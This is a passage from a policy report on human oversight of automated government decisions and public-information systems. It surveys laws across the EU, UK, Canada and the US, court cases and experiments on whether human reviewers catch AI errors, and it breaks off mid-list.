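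O'Keefe and colleagues consider a similarly blunt rule in *Law-Following AI*: governments could "just say no" to AI agents, or severely restrict them. They take no firm position, but give reasons to doubt the rule. Citizens would miss out on better public services. Regulators may need trusted AI to supervise private systems that people can no longer evaluate unaided. Foreign rivals might not adopt the same limits.

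These reasons are much weaker against a narrow ban than against a general one. A legislature could prohibit software that selects news articles for blocking because they criticise the government, or that sends people different versions of an official statement according to their politics. Neither use improves a public service, and a democracy has no reason to match a rival country's efficiency at censorship. A narrow ban is also easier to enforce than a duty to review outputs carefully, because an auditor can establish a violation by finding the prohibited system, without having to read 2,000 orders.

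A ban on using AI to block criticism would be hard to word. A government could call criticism misinformation and claim that the ban doesn't apply, so a court would still have to decide the software's actual purpose. The law would also have to forbid suppression whether a person or software chose the target, because a ban that covered only AI would not have stopped censorship by Maryland's film board.

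## Who has legal authority to intervene

A court can enforce a ban on political censorship only if somebody has the right to bring the case. Similarly, a duty officer needs legal authority to cancel a false flood alert, and a charity whose page has vanished needs someone who is legally obliged to hear its complaint. Most laws on automated government give rights to complain or sue to people the government has made a decision about. These laws work much better for someone who has lost a benefit than for the residents of a valley who have received the wrong warning.

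### Decisions about one person

Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person affected ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Governments will more often rely on a law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards.

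The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule on automated decisions in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she challenged her score, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, organisations could avoid the rule by having one calculate the score and another make the final decision.

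By the same reasoning, a takedown order would not be a human decision if Marta signed everything the classifier drafted. Regulators can impose large fines for such arrangements. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, describes a Dutch fine of nearly €825 million on Uber, whose software had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber is appealing and says people now take part in these decisions. Hennis adds that the duty stays with whoever decides about the person, so a department could not pass it to its software supplier.

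Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on February 5, 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may now make most significant decisions this way, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene if she wants.

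The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, but a minister can define it for particular kinds of case through regulations approved by Parliament. Ministers could therefore influence when the safeguards apply to their own departments. The police may omit the safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, as long as a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. The rule would not apply if an analyst could have looked at the result but never did.

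English public law also has an older duty, which does not depend on personal data, requiring public decision-makers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Lawyers cite the *Tameside* case of 1976 for this duty. In that case, the House of Lords ruled against the education secretary, who had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's school reforms. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies the duty to councils that use AI, and warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where the key data came from or how good they were.

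This duty could apply to an official who deletes web pages because a keyword search flagged them, without opening any of them. But a court will normally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, and somebody has to bring the case promptly. A challenge under *Tameside* can get a bad decision overturned weeks later, but it gives nobody the power to stop the deletions as they happen.

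### Canada's levels of impact

Canada's rules cover more software. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer makes the final decision. This includes software that only prepares a summary for the officer. The directive covers both AI and systems that use fixed rules, but not software that merely applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

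Each department assesses its own system and assigns it one of four impact levels. At Level I the effects are usually brief and reversible, and at Level IV they are irreversible and perpetual. The version in force in 2024 of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attached these requirements to them:

| Level | Who decides | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|
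| I and II | Software may decide without direct human involvement | No special approval |
| III | A human must make the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | A human must make the final decision | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The upper levels also require a fallback plan for when the system is unavailable. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

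Such a directive would probably cover Marta's takedown orders, because they affect the legal interests of whoever runs the site. It would not cover most public information, because an administrative decision must affect somebody's rights, privileges or interests. The guide expressly excludes a "chatbot that directs a client to government websites", but the directive does cover a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer. The directive would therefore apply if software gave an official wrong information about a benefit, but perhaps not if it gave the claimant the same information.

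### The American "high-impact" test

The American rules come closest to covering public information by name. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets conditions for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain uses qualify, including safety-critical functions of emergency services and the blocking, removal or hiding of protected speech.

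An agency must test such a system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. It must also provide suitable human oversight, a fail-safe where practicable and, where appropriate, timely human review for people harmed by a decision. If the system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it. Each agency's chief AI officer can classify a use as high-impact at any time and can also waive requirements. The officer must report each waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

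These powers all lie within the executive branch. The budget office wrote the memorandum and oversees compliance with it. A president can replace the memorandum, as Trump's administration replaced Biden's version. The memorandum excludes national security systems and any software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules".

Agencies decide for themselves whether an AI use that is presumed to be high-impact actually is, and the Department of Homeland Security has often decided that it isn't. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department classed as high-impact in its January inventory and 108 that it did not. The department had exempted another 46 presumed high-impact uses, generally because the software only supported a decision. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information for immigration officers.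 The department reasoned that ELITE produces only standardised address data, which are not a principal basis for action against anyone.

According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department revised the list in July, moving a few more tools out of the high-impact class and one airport screening tool into it. It gave no reason for one of the removals and erased the safeguards it had previously recorded for that tool. It also deleted, without explanation, its entry for AskTSA, which helped staff sort and summarise questions from the public.

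Froude (2026), of the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the department's reasoning relies on the myth that people can still judge independently after seeing an AI system's output. Her best example is a border surveillance tower that detects people and alerts agents. The department says the tower "merely alerts", but agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alert determines where they go. The argument is older than the current administration. Just Security criticised the department for using human review of the output as a reason to classify tools as not "rights-impacting", the term in Biden's rules.

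In August, the director of the federal personnel office gave an official reading of the test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). Under this reading, human oversight does not by itself exempt a use, and what matters is what actually justified the decision. The AI output was generally not a principal basis if an official examined the underlying documents and recorded her own reasons, but it was if officials in practice approved the output without reading the documents.

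This is more workable than Froude's position, which would make almost any AI output an official reads part of the basis for her actions. It still supports Froude's view of the tower, since an agent who sets out because of an alert has no other record to consult. For ELITE, the answer depends on what officers check before they act on an address, and the department's short explanation does not settle that. Kupor's memorandum concerns hiring and does not bind Homeland Security. Applied to Marta's case, it would make the classifier high-impact if each page gets 15 seconds of review, but possibly not if each gets ten minutes.

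### Where nobody has been "decided about"

Many mobile alert systems use cell broadcast, which sends a message to every phone connected to certain masts without identifying the phones' owners. Neither Article 22 nor its British replacement therefore gives recipients a right to human intervention. EU telecoms law requires mobile operators to transmit public warnings but lets each country choose who may issue them, so who may cancel a warning depends mainly on national emergency law and the issuing agency's own rules. In the United States, M-25-21 could apply, but only if the system uses AI. It does not cover a simple program that sends a warning when a gauge reads three metres, because that program follows human-defined rules.

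Blocking affects a site's owner more directly than its readers. A blogger might argue that an automated order against her site was a decision about her. The cancer charity could not make that argument under data protection law, which protects living people, not organisations. A reader who never finds the page has a weaker claim than the blogger, because he does not appear in the order.

M-25-21's presumption about protected speech offers little help when a government deletes its own pages, because the First Amendment does not protect the government's own speech. Any of the Pentagon's searches for diversity-related material that used only keywords would also be exempt from M-25-21.

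Chatbots fall outside these rules for a different reason. They usually inform people without formally deciding anything, as DSIT stressed in its record of the GOV.UK Chat pilot. A US agency could likewise argue that an answer on America.gov is not a principal basis for any federal action, even if the user acts on it. M-25-21 does describe a risk that can arise when software takes no action and gives no notice, which would include a chatbot withholding an answer, but that description does not widen the high-impact test.

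### The AI Act's list and its start dates

Human oversight duties under the EU's AI Act depend mainly on whether a system performs a listed high-risk use, rather than on whether it makes a decision about a person. Annex III, the main list, contains few public information systems. It includes AI that classifies emergency calls or dispatches emergency services, but not AI that warns the public of an emergency. During a flood, Article 14 would require human oversight of a program that ranks emergency calls, but might not require it for a program that tells residents to evacuate.

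The Annex also covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A tool that controls a reservoir could qualify, but a tool that issues public flood alerts is hard to describe as part of the water supply.

The Act's high-risk list also includes AI intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote. A government chatbot that explains which identity documents voters need has a different purpose, so a wrong answer would not make it high-risk, even if the error kept thousands of people from voting. The list has no separate entry for website filters or general government chatbots. Software that follows only rules written by people does not count as AI under the Act.

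Providers may also conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system stays in the high-risk class if the person who reviews its output before a decision cannot in fact overturn it. Providers who exempt themselves must still register the system in an EU database, so outsiders can find the exemption and question it. The Commission had proposed dropping this requirement, but it survived the negotiations (Freshfields, 2026).

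The high-risk rules have not yet started to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most transparency duties, including notice that a chatbot is AI |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I |
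| August 2, 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A public authority could run a high-risk system until August 2030 without Article 14's safeguards if it puts the system into service before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design. The amendments also help bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, to obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. These bodies can use the documents to investigate, but access does not give them the right to switch off the system.

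### Rules made for information

Under the EU's terrorist content regulation, which has applied since June 2022, a national authority can order a hosting company to remove terrorist content within one hour. The authority must give detailed reasons and may not take instructions from any other body in this work. The company and the person who posted the material can challenge the order in court.

The regulation gives a second authority the power to review orders that cross a border, but not purely domestic ones. Officials in the country where the company is based can examine a foreign order within 72 hours. If they find a serious or manifest violation of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order loses its effect and the company must restore the material. Two governments therefore share control, but the second can intervene only after the post has been removed.

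Under the regulation, a host that an authority has found to be exposed to terrorist content must take measures against that content. If the host uses automated tools, it must provide safeguards, especially human oversight and verification, to avoid removing lawful material. The regulation has no equivalent rule for a government classifier that finds posts and drafts removal orders. An official must be able to justify each order, but the regulation does not expressly require her to read the post first.

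The Digital Services Act brings in a person only after a complaint. When a larger online platform removes users' material as illegal or against its terms, they have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Article 20(6) requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. These rules bind platforms, so a ministry that deletes an article from its own website doesn't have to offer a complaints procedure under the Act. If a platform removes a post because an authority ordered it to, the useful appeal is usually to a court, since the platform's staff cannot cancel a government order.

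Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, anyone, including a government, who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. They need not do so if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page confirms that the duty has applied since August 2, 2026.

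The Commission's guidelines define public interest broadly. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* (2026) lists public administration and public health among the subjects covered, and explains that the exemption requires substantive review. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a material change after the editor has signed off.

A health ministry that publishes an AI-written page about a vaccine can therefore either label it as AI-generated or have an editor review it. Article 50(4) encourages human control but doesn't require it, so a ministry that adds the label can publish text that nobody has read. The rule may not cover chatbot answers, because an answer to one user may not count as published text. Chatbot users are entitled to know that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, but not to an answer from a human.

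### A judge who blocked too much

European human rights law protects people whom a blocking order unintentionally affects, whatever technology the authorities used. Ahmet Yildirim, a Turkish doctoral student, published his academic work and opinions on a website hosted by Google Sites. In June 2009, a Turkish criminal court ordered a block on a different site on the same service, whose owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The telecommunications authority said it could not block that site alone and asked the court to block all of Google Sites. The court agreed, and Yildirim lost access to his own pages. He asked the court to lift the block, but it refused.

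The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for the applicant in *Yildirim v. Turkey* (2012). Turkish law allowed courts to block a particular publication if they had sufficient grounds to suspect an offence, but did not authorise blocking a whole hosting service. The Turkish judges had also accepted the telecommunications authority's request without asking whether a narrower measure was possible. The European court held that blocking is permissible only under a legal framework that tightly controls its scope and provides effective judicial review.

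The human who approved this block was an independent judge with full authority to refuse it. Either he had no duty to ask how many other sites it would block, or he did not see that he had one. The *Freedman* rule would have brought the case before a court promptly, but that would not have helped Yildirim if the court had again taken the technicians' word. In light of the judgment, every blocking official should have to determine what else an order will block before signing it.

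When providers block an IP address, the numerical address of a server, they may also block many unrelated sites hosted there. In *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of freedom of expression after Russian authorities blocked a site about electronic publishing because it shared an address with a site about drugs. Italy's Piracy Shield gives providers 30 minutes to block an address, which leaves little time to check for other sites that use it.

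Readers are in a weaker position than site owners to challenge a block. In *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), three law professors who used YouTube for their work successfully challenged a block on the whole platform. A year earlier, the court had rejected a complaint from a man who was just one of many users of two blocked music sites. A reader apparently needs to show that the block affects him in some particular way, which will be hard if he does not know what the site contained.

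American courts have let readers challenge the removal of official web pages. In February 2025, a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore pages they had taken down under President Trump's order on gender. Doctors for America, a physicians' group, had sued because its members relied on the pages to treat patients. The judge found that the agencies had probably broken a law that requires adequate notice before they end significant information products. Whether or not software had selected the pages, the case required readers who noticed the loss, could prove that it harmed their work and could pay for a lawsuit.

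### Legal authority by system

Outside the agency, courts hold most of the power to intervene, and they can usually use it only when someone with a recognised interest asks them to.

| System | Who may or must intervene | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit decision, for comparison | An official, at the claimant's request | GDPR Article 22 or the law that authorises the decision; UK Article 22C |
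| Emergency alert | The issuing agency's authorised officials | National emergency law; in the US, also M-25-21 if the AI is high-impact |
| Website blocking order | The authority that issued it; a court, at the owner's request and sometimes a reader's | National blocking law; the right to free expression, as in *Yildirim* |
| Terrorist content removal order | The issuing authority; a court; for foreign orders, the authority where the host is based | EU terrorist content regulation |
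| Removal by an online platform | Qualified staff, after a complaint | Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) |
| Deletion of an official web page | The agency; a court, if someone with a sufficient interest sues | General administrative law, including *Tameside* in England and notice rules in the US |
| AI-written public-interest text | An editor, if the publisher wants to omit the AI label | AI Act, Article 50(4) |
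| Government chatbot answer | The agency that runs the chatbot; users generally have no right to a human answer | The agency's general powers and its contract with the supplier |

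## Do reviewers notice the system's errors?

An official with legal authority over a system can correct its errors only if she notices them. Most research on whether people notice such errors is about decisions on individuals, such as children at risk, defendants and job applicants. Little of it covers warnings, blocked pages or official chatbots, so conclusions about public information rest partly on analogy.

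Reviewers can accept a wrong output or overturn a right one. Critics of human oversight worry mostly about the first mistake, but an agency has to count both to know whether human review helps.

### When a check adds more errors than it removes

Suppose the classifier in Marta's office flags 2,000 pages a day and a team of reviewers checks every flag. They catch 40% of the wrong flags and mistakenly reverse 5% of the right ones. With these invented figures, whether the reviewers correct more errors than they introduce depends on how many of the classifier's flags are wrong.

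| | If 500 flags are wrong | If 40 flags are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags that reviewers catch | 200 | 16 |
| Wrong flags that they accept | 300 | 24 |
| Right flags that they reverse | 75 | 98 |
| Errors after review | 375 | 122 |

Review cuts the poor classifier's errors from 500 to 375 but raises the good classifier's errors from 40 to 122, even though the same reviewers work just as carefully in both cases.

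To get the general condition, let w be the share of flags that are wrong, c the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch, and r the share of right flags that they reverse. For every flag, review removes c × w errors on average and adds r × (1 − w). If both kinds of error are equally bad, review therefore helps only when

c × w > r × (1 − w)

This is equivalent to w > r ÷ (c + r). For Marta's team that is 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or about 11%, so at least 223 of the 2,000 flags would have to be wrong for the check to help.

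A regulator may not consider the two errors equally bad. When only 40 flags are wrong, the team saves 16 lawful pages and leaves 98 fake advertisements online. That is still worthwhile if taking down a lawful page does more than about six times the harm of leaving up a fake advertisement. Many people would accept that ratio for a newspaper article, but fewer would accept it for an anonymous pill shop.

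The number of reversals is, by itself, weak evidence of whether reviewers notice the system's errors. Marta's team reverses 275 flags a day with the poor classifier and 114 with the good one, and 98 of those 114 reversals are mistakes. To judge whether the safeguard works, a director would need to know c, r and w, which few agencies measure. Without them, she might conclude that it works because her staff reverse more than a hundred flags a day.

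### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the best evidence on this question from a working public agency. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the hotline in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the worker saw the label "mandatory screen-in" and needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

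Some database queries wrongly returned zeros for facts the model used, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low, though often only slightly. The researchers later recalculated the scores using data on 11,802 reports and compared them with what workers had done. Workers investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

Reviewers did better when the software underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Home visits generally supported their judgment. Of the families they investigated in this range, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others.

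This result is less encouraging for Marta than it looks. A takedown reviewer's main job is to reject flags that should not exist, but below the highest range of scores, workers did not clearly treat cases with overestimated scores differently from those with correct ones. Even in the highest range, workers investigated most of the wrongly labelled reports. Some of those families may have needed a visit because of what the caller said, since the "correct" score is only what the model would have produced without the fault.

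De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers succeeded partly because they could still consult the call and the underlying records, which contained the right information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. The researchers ask whether staff hired later, who had never worked without a score, would do as well.

The workers compensated for bad scores case by case, but they do not seem to have traced the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have found it if the screen had displayed the facts behind each score, although this might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. A reviewer can overrule dozens of strange outputs without realising that they have a common cause, and she would need to realise this before she could ask anyone to stop the system.

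### Reviewers with nothing else to go on

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested people who had no such independent evidence. Their 292 participants, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose estimates that were almost identical for both sources.

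In one group, 108 people had to submit the estimate as it stood. The other 184 could change it, and did so 63% of the time. Their changes made the results slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles from the student's true rank, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not make changes.

The monitors also adjusted the worst estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, less often than the others (60% versus 64%). When they did change one of the worst estimates, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others. These gaps are small, but monitoring should work better when the errors are large. People who could intervene were nevertheless more confident in their answers, and most participants thought that a human should almost always monitor important decisions of this kind.

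The monitors had the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback on their performance. Large errors probably occurred when a student was unusual in some way the profile did not show, so the estimate would have looked reasonable. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary for Oxford Law Blogs, the two researchers say that the balance between benefits and drawbacks will depend on the monitor's expertise and information, and on the software's reliability.

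Marta can at least read the page itself. But an official who reviews a chatbot's answers without checking the guidance behind them is in much the same position as these students, because a fluent answer based on an outdated child benefit threshold looks just like a correct one.

### Accepting the errors that seem right

Even a reviewer with enough evidence to spot errors may question only the outputs that conflict with what she already believes. People follow advice more readily when it fits their own views or a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence.

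The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to study how human oversight of AI affects discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some worked alone, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

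The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a bias against women. Neither system removed the bias against Italian applicants.

Participants often disregarded the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. But they were no more likely to disregard discriminatory advice than other advice. In the formula above, c and r would then be roughly equal, and a reviewer who overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate helps only if more than half of the outputs are wrong (w > 0.5). The comparison is approximate, because discrimination is a pattern across many choices and may not show in a single choice between two applicants.

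Earlier experiments in the Netherlands tested separately for automation bias and for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Researchers gave 605 citizens, and then another 904, a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow it if it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

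A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, their caution might fade over time, and officials in countries without such a scandal might never develop it.

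Selective adherence is especially dangerous when reviewers judge political speech. If Marta's classifier wrongly flags two articles about vaccines, one by a group she respects and one by a group she considers cranks, she may read the first carefully and immediately sign the removal order for the second. Her overall rate of catching errors could look good even if nearly all the wrongful removals affected people she disagrees with.

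### Is the pair better than the software alone?

If the software is more accurate than the official, an agency might get better results without her. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output.

The analysis measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average results divided by how widely individual results vary. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23). In other words, adding a person to a good AI often makes the result worse.

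The outcome depended mainly on who was better to begin with. When people were better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when AI was better, the pair fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

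People who are good at a task may also know when to trust themselves. People who can barely distinguish a real review from a fake one have no good way to tell which of the AI's verdicts to reject. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so an agency could not have decided whether to add a reviewer from the AI's accuracy alone.

The same team repeated the review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier review's figure, so there is no good evidence that the problem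 has become worse, but newer AI has not solved it.

Both analyses use averages, but an agency may care more about its worst mistakes. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy could still be worth having if she stops a mistaken order to evacuate a city. The law may also require a human reviewer regardless of the effect on accuracy. In that case, the comparison with people working alone matters more, and it favours people working with the system.

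The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a job, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. Marta's regulator could have the software find pages that mention prescription drugs and prices, without giving a verdict, and have an official decide whether each page was selling something. The official would have no recommendation to defer to, but the work would take longer.

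### Experiments with language models

Little of this research has shown working officials a language model's output. One exception is a randomised trial with social service caseworkers, which *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to American food assistance, summarises briefly. The paper reports that accurate chatbots could help caseworkers answer factual questions, but that how best to combine caseworkers and chatbots remained an important problem. As in the older research, the safety of this help depends on how well caseworkers can notice wrong answers.

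*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment on the benefits of generative AI for public-sector office work. The weaker half of performers gained most, but the stronger half also became significantly faster. The paper warns against relying too heavily on AI for complex analysis, where human expertise still mattered. This could weaken oversight, because the staff who gain most from the tool may be the least able to check it.

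People without special expertise are often the first to read a government chatbot's answer, so any review falls to them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who used a chatbot to search for information. Trust in chatbots helped them when the first answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Those who felt familiar with chatbots were also less accurate after a wrong answer. Trust seems to make people reject fewer right answers and catch fewer wrong ones, which lowers both rates in the formula. Whether that is good for them depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, which they usually don't know.

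Small obstacles can also discourage corrections. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures that AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They could accept each figure or flag it as wrong, and some also had to enter the correct value for any figure they flagged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that participants corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. If Marta's employer lets her sign an order with one click but makes her write a paragraph to reject it, she faces the same obstacle.

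The newer experiments broadly confirm the older ones, and do not suggest that people notice a language model's mistakes more easily than those of earlier software. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, on behavioural research in public administration, lists automation bias and selective adherence among the risks for civil servants who use AI, and calls for research on how to use it safely.

### Why the results conflict

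A finding of no automation bias does not necessarily mean that reviewers noticed the system's errors, because researchers measure the bias differently. The Dutch experiments compared how people responded to advice from an algorithm and from a human expert, so someone who accepted wrong advice from both would show no automation bias. The same person would count as a clear case in studies that measure how often people accept a mistaken output.

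Differences in what information the reviewers had explain more. Allegheny's call workers had the call and the original records, whereas the participants in Zurich had only the information the model had. Access to the underlying evidence may matter more than expertise, since without it even an expert has little to check the model's output against.

The reviewer's stake in the task also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully. This may also be true of an official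 who has the expertise but has signed 200 orders a day for a year.

Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on when they see the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements. In the first experiment, 150 participants each judged three cases with help from a supposed AI system, whose advice contradicted the evidence in the last case. Across two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before making their own judgment. They may have treated the AI's verdict as a starting point and adjusted it too little.

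Government systems usually show the recommendation first. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. These figures are weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than they seem, because an 18% risk may be high compared with other prisoners. A high-risk rating is therefore not necessarily wrong when the prisoner does not reoffend. To show that officials miss errors, researchers would need to know which ratings were unjustified on the evidence available at the time.

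Experiments also tend to contain far more errors than a good system makes. In the Spanish study, the AI was wrong in one case out of three. A reviewer who sees an error in only one case out of fifty may well stop looking for them, so the catch rate from such an experiment could be too high. If rarer errors cut the catch rate of Marta's team from 40% to 20%, and the team still reversed 5% of right flags, review would help only if more than 20% of flags were wrong. Better software makes a human check less useful because it leaves fewer errors to catch and may also make reviewers less watchful.

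The same problem complicates the advice to flag fewer pages so that officials can read each one properly. If a regulator raises the classifier's threshold, the remaining flags will probably be right more often. Reviewers will have more time for each page, but they will have to be very reluctant to reverse a flag, or they will do more harm than good.

Workload can push reviewers in the opposite direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely more on software. A rushed reviewer who signs everything neither catches errors nor adds any, so c and r both fall to zero. Extra time helps only if she can use it to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

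Finally, reviewers can't learn to make that distinction unless somebody tells them whether their decisions were right. Sele and Chugunova deliberately gave no feedback, because in many real uses nobody finds out quickly whether a prediction was right. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they lacked such feedback, and asked for guidance on when to override. Marta would get feedback mainly from complaints, so if the charity never complains, she will go on believing the order against it was right.

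### Errors that never reach a reviewer

All of these studies begin after an output is on someone's screen. They can estimate how often people accept a bad flag, but not how often people catch an item that the system never displayed. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish commission errors, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

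The Allegheny study does include omission errors, and workers handled them well, which is the most encouraging result in this research. But that result depends on somebody having telephoned about each child, which led a worker to consider the case however low its score. Most filters have no such call to prompt a review. For example, nobody calls about a fake advertisement that scores below Marta's threshold, or about an honest question that a chatbot's guardrail refuses to answer.

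Suppose Marta's classifier scans 100,000 pages a day and flags 2,000, 500 of them wrongly. It also misses 300 fake advertisements among the other 98,000 pages, so it makes 800 errors in total. Review reduces the errors on flagged pages from 500 to 375, and the director's report on those pages would show a cut of 25%. Total errors fall by only 16%, to 675. Reviewers see only the flagged pages, so even perfect reviewers would leave the 300 missed advertisements.

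The regulator would have to randomly sample the pages that the classifier ignored to find out about the missed advertisements. Only about three in a thousand of those pages are fake advertisements. A sample of 500 pages would contain one or two on average, but about one time in five it would contain none, in which case the director could easily conclude that there was no problem. She would need about 980 pages for a 95% chance of including at least one. If her staff recognised only 40% of the advertisements they reviewed, she would need about 2,450 pages for a 95% chance that they noticed at least one.

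## Do operators know enough to intervene?

An official who notices an error still has to work out which control will put it right. She needs four kinds of knowledge:

- Knowledge of the subject, such as how rivers flood or what counts as advertising a medicine.
- Knowledge of the system's normal limits, meaning which inputs it handles well and where it tends to fail.
- Knowledge of its present state, including the data it is using, what it has already sent and what it will do next.
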